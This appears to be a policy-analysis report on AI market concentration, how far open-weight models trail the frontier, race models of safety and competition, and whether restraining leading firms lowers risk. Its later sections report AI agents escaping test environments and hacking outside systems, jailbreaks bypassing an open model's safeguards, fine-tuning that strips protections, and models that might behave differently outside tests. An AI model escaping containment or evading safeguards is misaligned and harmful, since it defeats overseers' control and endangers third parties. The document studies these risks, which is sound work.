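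It is hard to say whether this number is rising, because the developers it includes change and the scores for earlier years are incomplete. Counts of open-weight developers are clearer. In the 12 months to May 2026, at least five developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai) released an open-weight model as good as the best model of any kind from a year earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already noticed a growing number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier when it tested a Moonshot model from November 2025. Amazon has since joined the open-weight frontier with a model called Ergo.

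Developers have to keep releasing models to stay in this group. OpenAI's open model of August 2025 was less than a year behind when it came out, but by the following May it scored 6.5 points below o3.

### How far behind the open models are

The latest estimate puts open-weight models about three months behind the proprietary frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Other estimates from 2026 range from two to eight months, mainly because they use different tests and define catching up differently.

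Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading model in the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. However, this method treats an open model as having caught up if it wins in just 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the scoring. If the open model's actual score has to be higher than the leading model's, the average gap is six months. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

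CAISI (2026) got a longer lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro by treating models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

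On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. It got 90 percent on a well-known set of public science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96, but only 44 percent on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, where GPT-5.5 got 78. Developers can prepare for public tests, and open-weight developers may do so more aggressively than others. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest.

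In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had nearly erased the American lead, after it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding. However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at hacking tasks.

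Estimates also differ on whether the gap between open-weight models and the frontier is closing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months by mid-2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the best open model evaluated. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the same model only 3.4 months behind on a general index. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reported no further narrowing for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

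Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more optimistic about open models, which Mozilla champions. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, measured by the length of task they can complete. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. For open models it doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the other evidence gives little reason to expect that.

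The best open-weight developers appear to trail the frontier by about three to four months on popular public tests and perhaps six to eight months on tests that are harder to prepare for. All these estimates put the gap well under a year.

### Shares of the market

Sales are more concentrated than these counts suggest, but the data are poor. The OECD says market shares are difficult to obtain. Demirer and colleagues have detailed figures for OpenRouter, whose customers are disproportionately start-ups and programmers, but they warn against treating these shares as representative of the global market. The figures also exclude people who simply use ChatGPT.

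A few firms had most of the usage on OpenRouter at any one time. Google and Anthropic together had more than half until September 2025. Anthropic's share reached 50 percent early that year, and Google's rose to just over 40 percent by midyear. Then xAI took a lot of usage from both with a coding model. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen each had between 1 and 10 percent.

The number of sellers grew much faster. OpenRouter had listed models from 43 creators by the start of 2025 and from 85 by December. But 75 of the 85 make open models, and some of those modify other companies' models instead of training their own. The number of closed-model creators had stayed at ten since April. These totals count every creator ever listed, so they can't fall either.

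The paper's introduction puts open models' share of tokens below 30 percent throughout, but a later section gives a peak of 45 percent in August 2025 and a fall to 25 percent by December. At a tenth of the price of closed models, open models with 25 percent of tokens would earn about 3 percent of the revenue.

This may have changed in 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

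| Who counts as a developer | Number | Date | Source | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has held the top position | 3, or 4 with xAI | December 2025 | Demirer and colleagues; Epoch AI | Flat |
| On the economic frontier of quality and price | 8 | April 2026 | OECD | Rising |
| Has trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 | Mid-2025 | Epoch AI | Rising |
| Released an open-weight model less than a year behind the frontier | At least 5 | Year to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Rising |
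| Within about a year of the frontier, open or closed | At least 9 | May 2026 | Epoch AI; CAISI | Unclear |
| Sells a closed model on OpenRouter | 10 | December 2025 | Demirer and colleagues | Flat |
| Sells any model on OpenRouter | 85 | December 2025 | Demirer and colleagues | Rising |

### What adds developers

The falling cost of matching an existing model, which Goldstein and Salib rely on, is visible in Epoch AI's data. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about a eleventh of the estimated training compute. (The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.)

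Published methods help newcomers avoid expensive mistakes. Much of this information now comes from companies behind the frontier. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai disclose enough for Epoch AI to estimate their training compute with some confidence, but Epoch can only guess how much OpenAI used for its recent models. A new developer can therefore learn in detail how to build a model a few months behind the frontier, but much less about how to reach the frontier.

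Open weights let a company skip most of the training and sell a version of someone else's model adapted for, say, legal research. This explains much of the growth in sellers, but a company that can adapt Kimi K3 can't necessarily train the next one.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers independently. But it requires access to the stronger model, so other developers can't distil the leaders' best models if the leaders keep them to themselves. American developers and officials have also begun to crack down on distillation.

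### What removes them

The largest training runs are becoming too expensive for most organisations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 24 times as much compute for Grok 4 in 2025 as OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier, although the Grok figure is speculative. The five largest American technology companies made capital investments of $400 billion in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. A developer can also rent computing power, sometimes from a competitor, as Anthropic does.

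Chinese developers have a particular problem with chips. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026). China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, so the national gap could be larger or smaller.

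Until recently, Chinese developers could get around the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that if Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up to nine months behind.

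The rule could change the counts substantially, because four of the nine developers within a year of the frontier are Chinese, as are four of the five that had released competitive open-weight models by May. A nine-month lag would still keep the Chinese developers within a year of the frontier, but only narrowly.

The leaders may also pull away by using their own models to do research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

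Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader that suddenly doubles its speed. If the follower continues at the old speed, it will be eight months behind after a year and a full year behind after 20 months. At that point it would no longer count as a serious developer, even though its own models had improved the whole time.

The follower would probably speed up too, since it can use AI for research, including models that the leader sells. A three-month lag in December 2026 is also hard to reconcile with a leader that is already pulling away. But Raschka's figure comes from released models, and the lead in unreleased ones could be growing without affecting public scores. If the leaders pull away, the number of developers within a year of the frontier will fall, though the number of companies selling AI models may keep rising.

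## Whether competition makes AI developers safer or more careless

If competition makes AI developers more careful, nine serious developers could each be safer than a monopolist. If it makes them cut corners, each new rival makes the existing developers more dangerous and adds another that could cause an accident. Mathematical models support both views, and studies of other industries have also found mixed results. The reason those results differ helps predict which parts of AI safety will improve with competition.

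### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

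A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The teams' "enmity", e, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is close to 0, the most reckless team nearly always wins. If µ is 5, a skilled team can be so far ahead that its rivals could not catch up even by dropping every precaution.

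Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If there are n teams and each makes its best choice given what the others do, they all choose

s = µ / (en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en

and the risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With five teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the formula gives s = 0.4 and a 60 percent risk of disaster. The teams stop there because cutting safety further would gain them nothing. If one team cut its safety by another 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e = 0.2, so the team would gain 0.002. But it wins one race in five, and in those races its AI would be 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it would also lose 0.002.

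With two teams, each wins half the time, so the expected loss from the same cut is 0.005. Even starting from complete safety, the gain from the cut is no larger than that, so neither team cuts anything and the risk is zero. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because a team's own recklessness harms it only when it wins, and each team becomes less likely to win.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. If capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. A leader with a close rival takes large risks, while one with a big lead can afford to be safe. At an enmity of 0.5, the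 formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 5 | 5 teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, with two exceptions, both when skill matters much more than risk-taking. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and µ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) is 5, all teams still choose complete safety with as many as ten competing. If each team knows its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

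The risk also falls when teams are less hostile to each other. The paper therefore suggests building trust, sharing discoveries and encouraging teams to merge. Competition authorities, by contrast, discourage mergers between large rivals.

Nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry, so the percentages are illustrations. Armstrong's model also describes a single race with no customers. OpenAI sells a series of AI models and could lose business after an accident with one of them, which gives it a reason for caution that Armstrong's teams lack. Much of the result follows from assuming that precautions slow teams down and that only first place counts. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes a similar assumption, that each place in the race is worth less than the one above it, and concludes that companies could keep cutting safety until winning was barely worthwhile.

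### Models with more than one finish

More recent models are closer to the present industry, and those that vary the number of developers mostly agree with Armstrong. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why labs go too fast. Each lab gains commercially by arriving before its rivals, and each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. A lab with N − 1 rivals will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least

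Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves a lab's chance of the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures for three labs, this hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. For an industry that chose one speed for everyone it would be r alone, or 0.25 percent, so competing labs demand about 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

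In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison between two labs and three is more informative than either number, though it also depends on the assumed value of the prize.

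In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This result conflicts with the view that openness is dangerous. However, real publication is late and incomplete, and it also helps foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry that divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting those resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to be worse off from reaching AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

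In the same model, cutting off computing power could backfire. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can lower the risk, because they spend part of the extra on safety. The models differ on how competitors respond when one firm holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect competitors to slow down too if the firm's promise to do so is credible. In Gan's scenario, competitors slow only partly, cutting the share of their computing power they spend on research from 50 percent to 35 percent.

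### When rivals can watch each other

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh get a more hopeful result by letting two firms watch each other and respond. Each firm advances until it decides to stop for good. If one stops at a point where further progress would add more danger than profit, its rival sees this at once, knows that nobody is chasing it any more, and has no reason to continue. Since each firm can predict that response, neither goes past that point.

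Whether two rival firms both stop racing depends on how quickly each can detect that the other has stopped. If detection is slow, a firm that stops alone may lose a lot of ground before its rival responds. The two can then race forever, which makes disaster certain. They also need some trust, because a firm that thinks its rival would never stop has little reason to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which firms can slow down and speed up again. They risk disaster only when their AI gets ahead of what safety researchers can handle. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 6 percent a year if they race, and by 3 percent if they keep to the speed of safety research, which is half the racing speed. They do better by slowing down together only if racing carries a risk of disaster above 3 percent a year. The two can sustain the slower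 pace without any government or contract when the risk is high enough, but they race when it is low. The public might find even a risk that low intolerable, such as a 2 percent annual chance of disaster.

Hidden progress makes the slower pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead in private before its rival finds out. This differs from Armstrong's result that ignorance is safest because the two models involve different information. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are, and a leader that discovers a close competitor cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has slowed down, which lets them reward it by slowing down too. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, which models states instead of companies, competitors that learn they are far apart in capability relax, and those that learn they are close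 take much greater risks. In that model, public information is usually less dangerous than private information.

### When accidents cost the company money

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which competition makes companies spend more on safety. One developer supplies a model to several businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money. An agency that makes its chatbot safer therefore has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Agencies acting together would spend less on safety, because moving customers from one agency to another would not benefit the group.

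The equations imply that three competing agencies would choose about 29 percent more safety training than they would if they maximised their joint profit, assuming that their products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that accidents halve when safety training doubles. But if there were six agencies instead of three, each would choose about 16 percent less safety training, because each would sell less and so save less by preventing accidents.

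The result depends on the company paying for its own accidents. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the AI developer bears none of the accident costs directly. The developer may spend too little on safety because it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. Tsoy's model therefore helps explain why a bank would want a reliable chatbot, but it is a poor guide to whether competition between Anthropic and OpenAI makes them more careful about loss of control.

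### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers played a simplified AI race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps. Unsafe development gave a larger immediate reward but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Races lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

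The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically fragile.

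The pattern looks like a race to the bottom between two people, but the researchers found it only after their predictions had failed. Each participant had only one opponent, so the experiment can't show whether more competitors make people more reckless. In the theoretical model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, falling behind can have the opposite effect, since a weak or only moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

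### The race to the top

People who think competition improves safety usually argue first that customers will favor safer products. A company choosing between two coding agents, for example, will avoid the one known for deleting files. Insurers could add pressure by charging careless developers more for coverage, at least for accidents common enough to price. Rivals also have a reason to look for each other's failures, and OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they can do so when they tested each other's models in 2025.

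Amodei thinks competition for staff can also encourage responsible practices. When Anthropic adopts such a practice, some people take jobs there because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He calls this theory the "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from trying to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

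This mechanism is plausible, because AI researchers understand a developer's safety work better than most customers do, and they are scarce enough that companies compete to hire them. But the account comes from the head of the company it makes look good, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. He also concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He adds that the Race to the Top works best for a company in the lead, and being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

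Gan's model shows how companies could compete to look responsible and still race. If every lab raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. But the labs also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, because each can now go faster at less risk. If they also agreed on a common speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

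A monopolist would not face this pressure. Vipra and Korinek point out that a concentrated industry might take better account of accidents and misuse, because competition can push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. In Gan's formula, the threshold for delay is as low for a single lab as for a coordinated industry. A single lab could spend another three months testing a model without losing customers to a rival.

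A monopoly loses less business by being cautious than a company with competitors does, but it also has less commercial reason to be cautious, because it could skip safety tests without losing customers to anyone. Vipra and Korinek say that market discipline is weaker when there are few suppliers, and they want regulators to set quality standards, including safety standards, for the most capable models. The monopoly's remaining reason for caution is fear of a disaster that would destroy its own business, which depends on its managers believing in the danger.

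### Emissions tests, hospitals and banks

Garages that carry out official vehicle emissions tests compete for drivers who want to pass, although other people breathe the pollution when a test is too lenient. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The study measured an association, so something else about areas with many garages could explain part of it.

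Competition among English hospitals, by contrast, seems to have made them safer. In 2006 the National Health Service began to let patients choose among five hospitals and paid each hospital a fixed price per treatment, as NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* describes. Because hospitals could no longer compete on price, they had to attract patients with better care. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared how results at 162 hospitals changed after the reform in places with more and less room for competition. Patients in the more competitive places became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

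According to an automated summary of *Death by Market Power*, a 10-point rise in concentration was associated with 2.46 percent more heart-attack deaths. The scale is presumably 0 to 100, since 10 points on the usual scale of 0 to 10,000 would be negligible. The researchers compared changes over time, so permanent differences between the areas cannot explain the result, but something else that changed in the competitive areas at the same time could.

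The fixed price was probably important. In the 1990s, English hospitals had bargained with local health authorities over price as well. Carol Propper and other colleagues found that hospitals facing more competition then had more deaths after heart attacks. Buyers could easily see price but not quality, so hospitals had a reason to save money on quality.

Banking research is divided on whether competition makes banks safer. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) found that American banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that investors thought them safer. A bank that expects years of good profits has a lot to lose by failing. Competition reduces those profits and makes taking risks more attractive, and small depositors have little reason to object because the government insures their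 money. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in 2005 that banks with little competition charge higher interest, which pushes their borrowers into riskier projects, so more competition could make banks safer.

Competition improves safety when buyers want safety and can tell which sellers provide it. Patients want to survive, and they or their doctors can learn something about which hospitals are good. Drivers can tell which garages are lenient about vehicle inspections, but they prefer the lenient ones. Insured depositors have no reason to find out how safe a bank is.

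Competition should help with ordinary AI mistakes, because a software company soon notices if an agent breaks its code, and can switch to another. It may do less to prevent misuse. Safeguards that stop a model from helping hackers sometimes block honest customers too, and those customers may prefer a more permissive model while other people bear the risk. Loss of control is even harder for buyers to judge. A model that behaves well in every test could be safe or could behave differently outside the tests, and most of the people it might harm would never have bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harm to third parties as a market failure, because companies don't pay the full cost of what they sell.

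### What AI companies have done under pressure

Some companies' safety policies take into account what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the decision, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind also said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

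Anthropic's policy already had a clause like OpenAI's, based on the reasoning that if a competitor was about to endanger the world anyway, Anthropic would add little to the risk by lowering its own safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense for one company to make such promises while its competitors pressed ahead.

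Each of these clauses is reasonable for a company acting alone, because withholding a dangerous model protects people less when another is already on sale. But when several leading companies have such clauses, one careless competitor can allow all the others to lower their standards. This resembles Armstrong's race, except that the companies have published the conditions under which they would cut their precautions.

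There is also some evidence that testing has become shorter. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. These explanations could both be true, since automated tests save time on known dangers, but people looking for new ones still need time to experiment.

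*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which developers earn more from quick releases as their AI systems become more capable. Developers in the model therefore spend less on new tests for unfamiliar risks and take longer to notice that a danger has crossed a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one.

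At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," as *Racing to Ruin* recounts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement described the same competitive pressure.

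Executives have an obvious interest in blaming competitors for risks they choose to take, and they can sound responsible without giving anything up by saying they would slow down if everyone else did. But their statements match their companies' policies, and Anthropic drew criticism for its revision that it could have avoided by keeping its old pledge. Rivalry fairly clearly affects how much caution the leading developers will promise. It is much less clear that going from three rivals to nine increases the pressure, because no study has compared AI developers' safety work before and after a new competitor arrived.

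The best recent example of a race to the top is outside evaluation. Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators it promised in September 2026, and that month it and five other companies signed the White House accord, which includes outside audits. Under Amodei's theory, good practices should spread this way, although a request from the president may have persuaded the other companies more than the fear of losing recruits did. The accord also leaves each company as free to speed up as before, so Gan expects it to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

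## Whether restraining only the leading firms would lower the risk

Restraining only the leading firms could substantially lower the risk of losing control of an AI system, at least for a while, because loss of control is most likely to start with the most capable systems, which few companies have. To have this effect, the restraint would have to limit what the leading firms can build, which antitrust law does not normally do. It would do much less to stop criminals from using AI to hack computers or make biological weapons. A hacker needs only a model capable enough for the task, and other firms build one within months of the leaders.

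### Dangers that start at the frontier

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern". OpenAI also raised serious unresolved questions about the safety of systems that help build more powerful successors, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If such a system had goals its developers did not intend, it could pass them on to the next model, and people might not notice if the research moved faster than they could check it. A company whose models can't yet do research does not run this risk.

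The best argument for focusing on a few firms is that the companies with the most compute will probably encounter such dangers first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* suggests that governments could therefore oversee the most dangerous training runs by monitoring only the largest computing clusters.

However, followers can lose control of their systems too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. Independent researchers also reported an escape by Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired report republished by ChinaTechNews. These incidents were far from catastrophic. But if systems become hard to control at a certain level of ability, followers will reach that level too. Restraining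 the leaders will then help only if somebody learns to control such systems before followers reach that level.

### Dangers that start at a threshold

Hacking is the best-documented danger that spreads as trailing firms catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build complete exploits (programs that break into software through its flaws) without human help. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

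*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that five months after Anthropic's announcement, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

Fasano and colleagues published this through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the British government's tests point to the same conclusion. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compared Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on simulated corporate networks. On one network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*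 (2026). Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, and the model never refused.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. The networks also had no human defenders, so a real company might be much harder to attack. The leading firms kept an advantage, since neither model completed AISI's hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already completed.

### How long safeguards last

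A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor requests, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but users can train it not to. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research in which fine-tuning (further training) on fewer than 100 examples reversed models' protections against misuse.

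Developers can get more durable protection by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on fairly small models (6.9 billion parameters). None of the defences it tested withstood attackers who both fine-tuned the model and gave it relevant information to read.

The evidence is thinner on biological weapons than on hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an evaluation by SaferAI found GLM-5.2 some months behind the leaders in biology. The model refused none of SaferAI's risky tasks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found the strongest biological guardrails in a handful of closed models. SecureBio adds that these guardrails offer little practical security if people can download a capable and permissive model instead.

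Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reported that this version was at most marginally better on biological tests than existing open-weight models, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. This was a reasonable test of what one release would add. But if every developer compares its new model with those already available, each can truthfully say that its model adds little, while the models criminals can download keep improving.

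Some people think the danger from open-weight models is exaggerated. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of serious harm. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

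Lambert gives a good example of why an exploit alone does not cause a disaster. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Lambert's evidence counts against predictions of immediate chaos, but we can learn little about rare catastrophes from a few quiet weeks.

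### Adding up the risks

Suppose that eight developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is one developer's risk. For eight developers at 1 percent, P is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 percent. If a government halves the risk at three of them, the total falls only to 6.3 percent, because the other five are as dangerous as before.

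Suppose instead that the danger is concentrated at the frontier, with three leaders carrying a risk of 2 percent each and five followers 0.2 percent each. Halving the leaders' risk now reduces the total from 6.8 percent to 3.9 percent. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the effect of restraining the leaders depends on where the danger is.

| Assumed yearly risk | Total | After halving the risk at three leaders | After splitting one leader into two equally risky firms |
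|---|---|---|---|
| Eight developers at 1% | 7.7% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Three leaders at 2%, five followers at 0.2% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 8.7% |

Splitting an AI firm in two raises the total risk of catastrophe if each new firm is as risky as the old one. If each were half as risky, the total would barely change. Supporters of a break-up who want to reduce that risk therefore have to show that each successor would be less than half as dangerous as the original.

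Accidents at different developers may not be independent. Developers copy each other's methods, so the same flaw could make many of their systems fail together. In the extreme case, all eight developers, each with a 1 percent risk, would have their accident in the same year or not at all. The total risk would then be 1 percent, instead of the 7.7 percent that assumes independence. Halving the risk at three of them would not lower the total, because the other five would still have a 1 percent risk of failing together.

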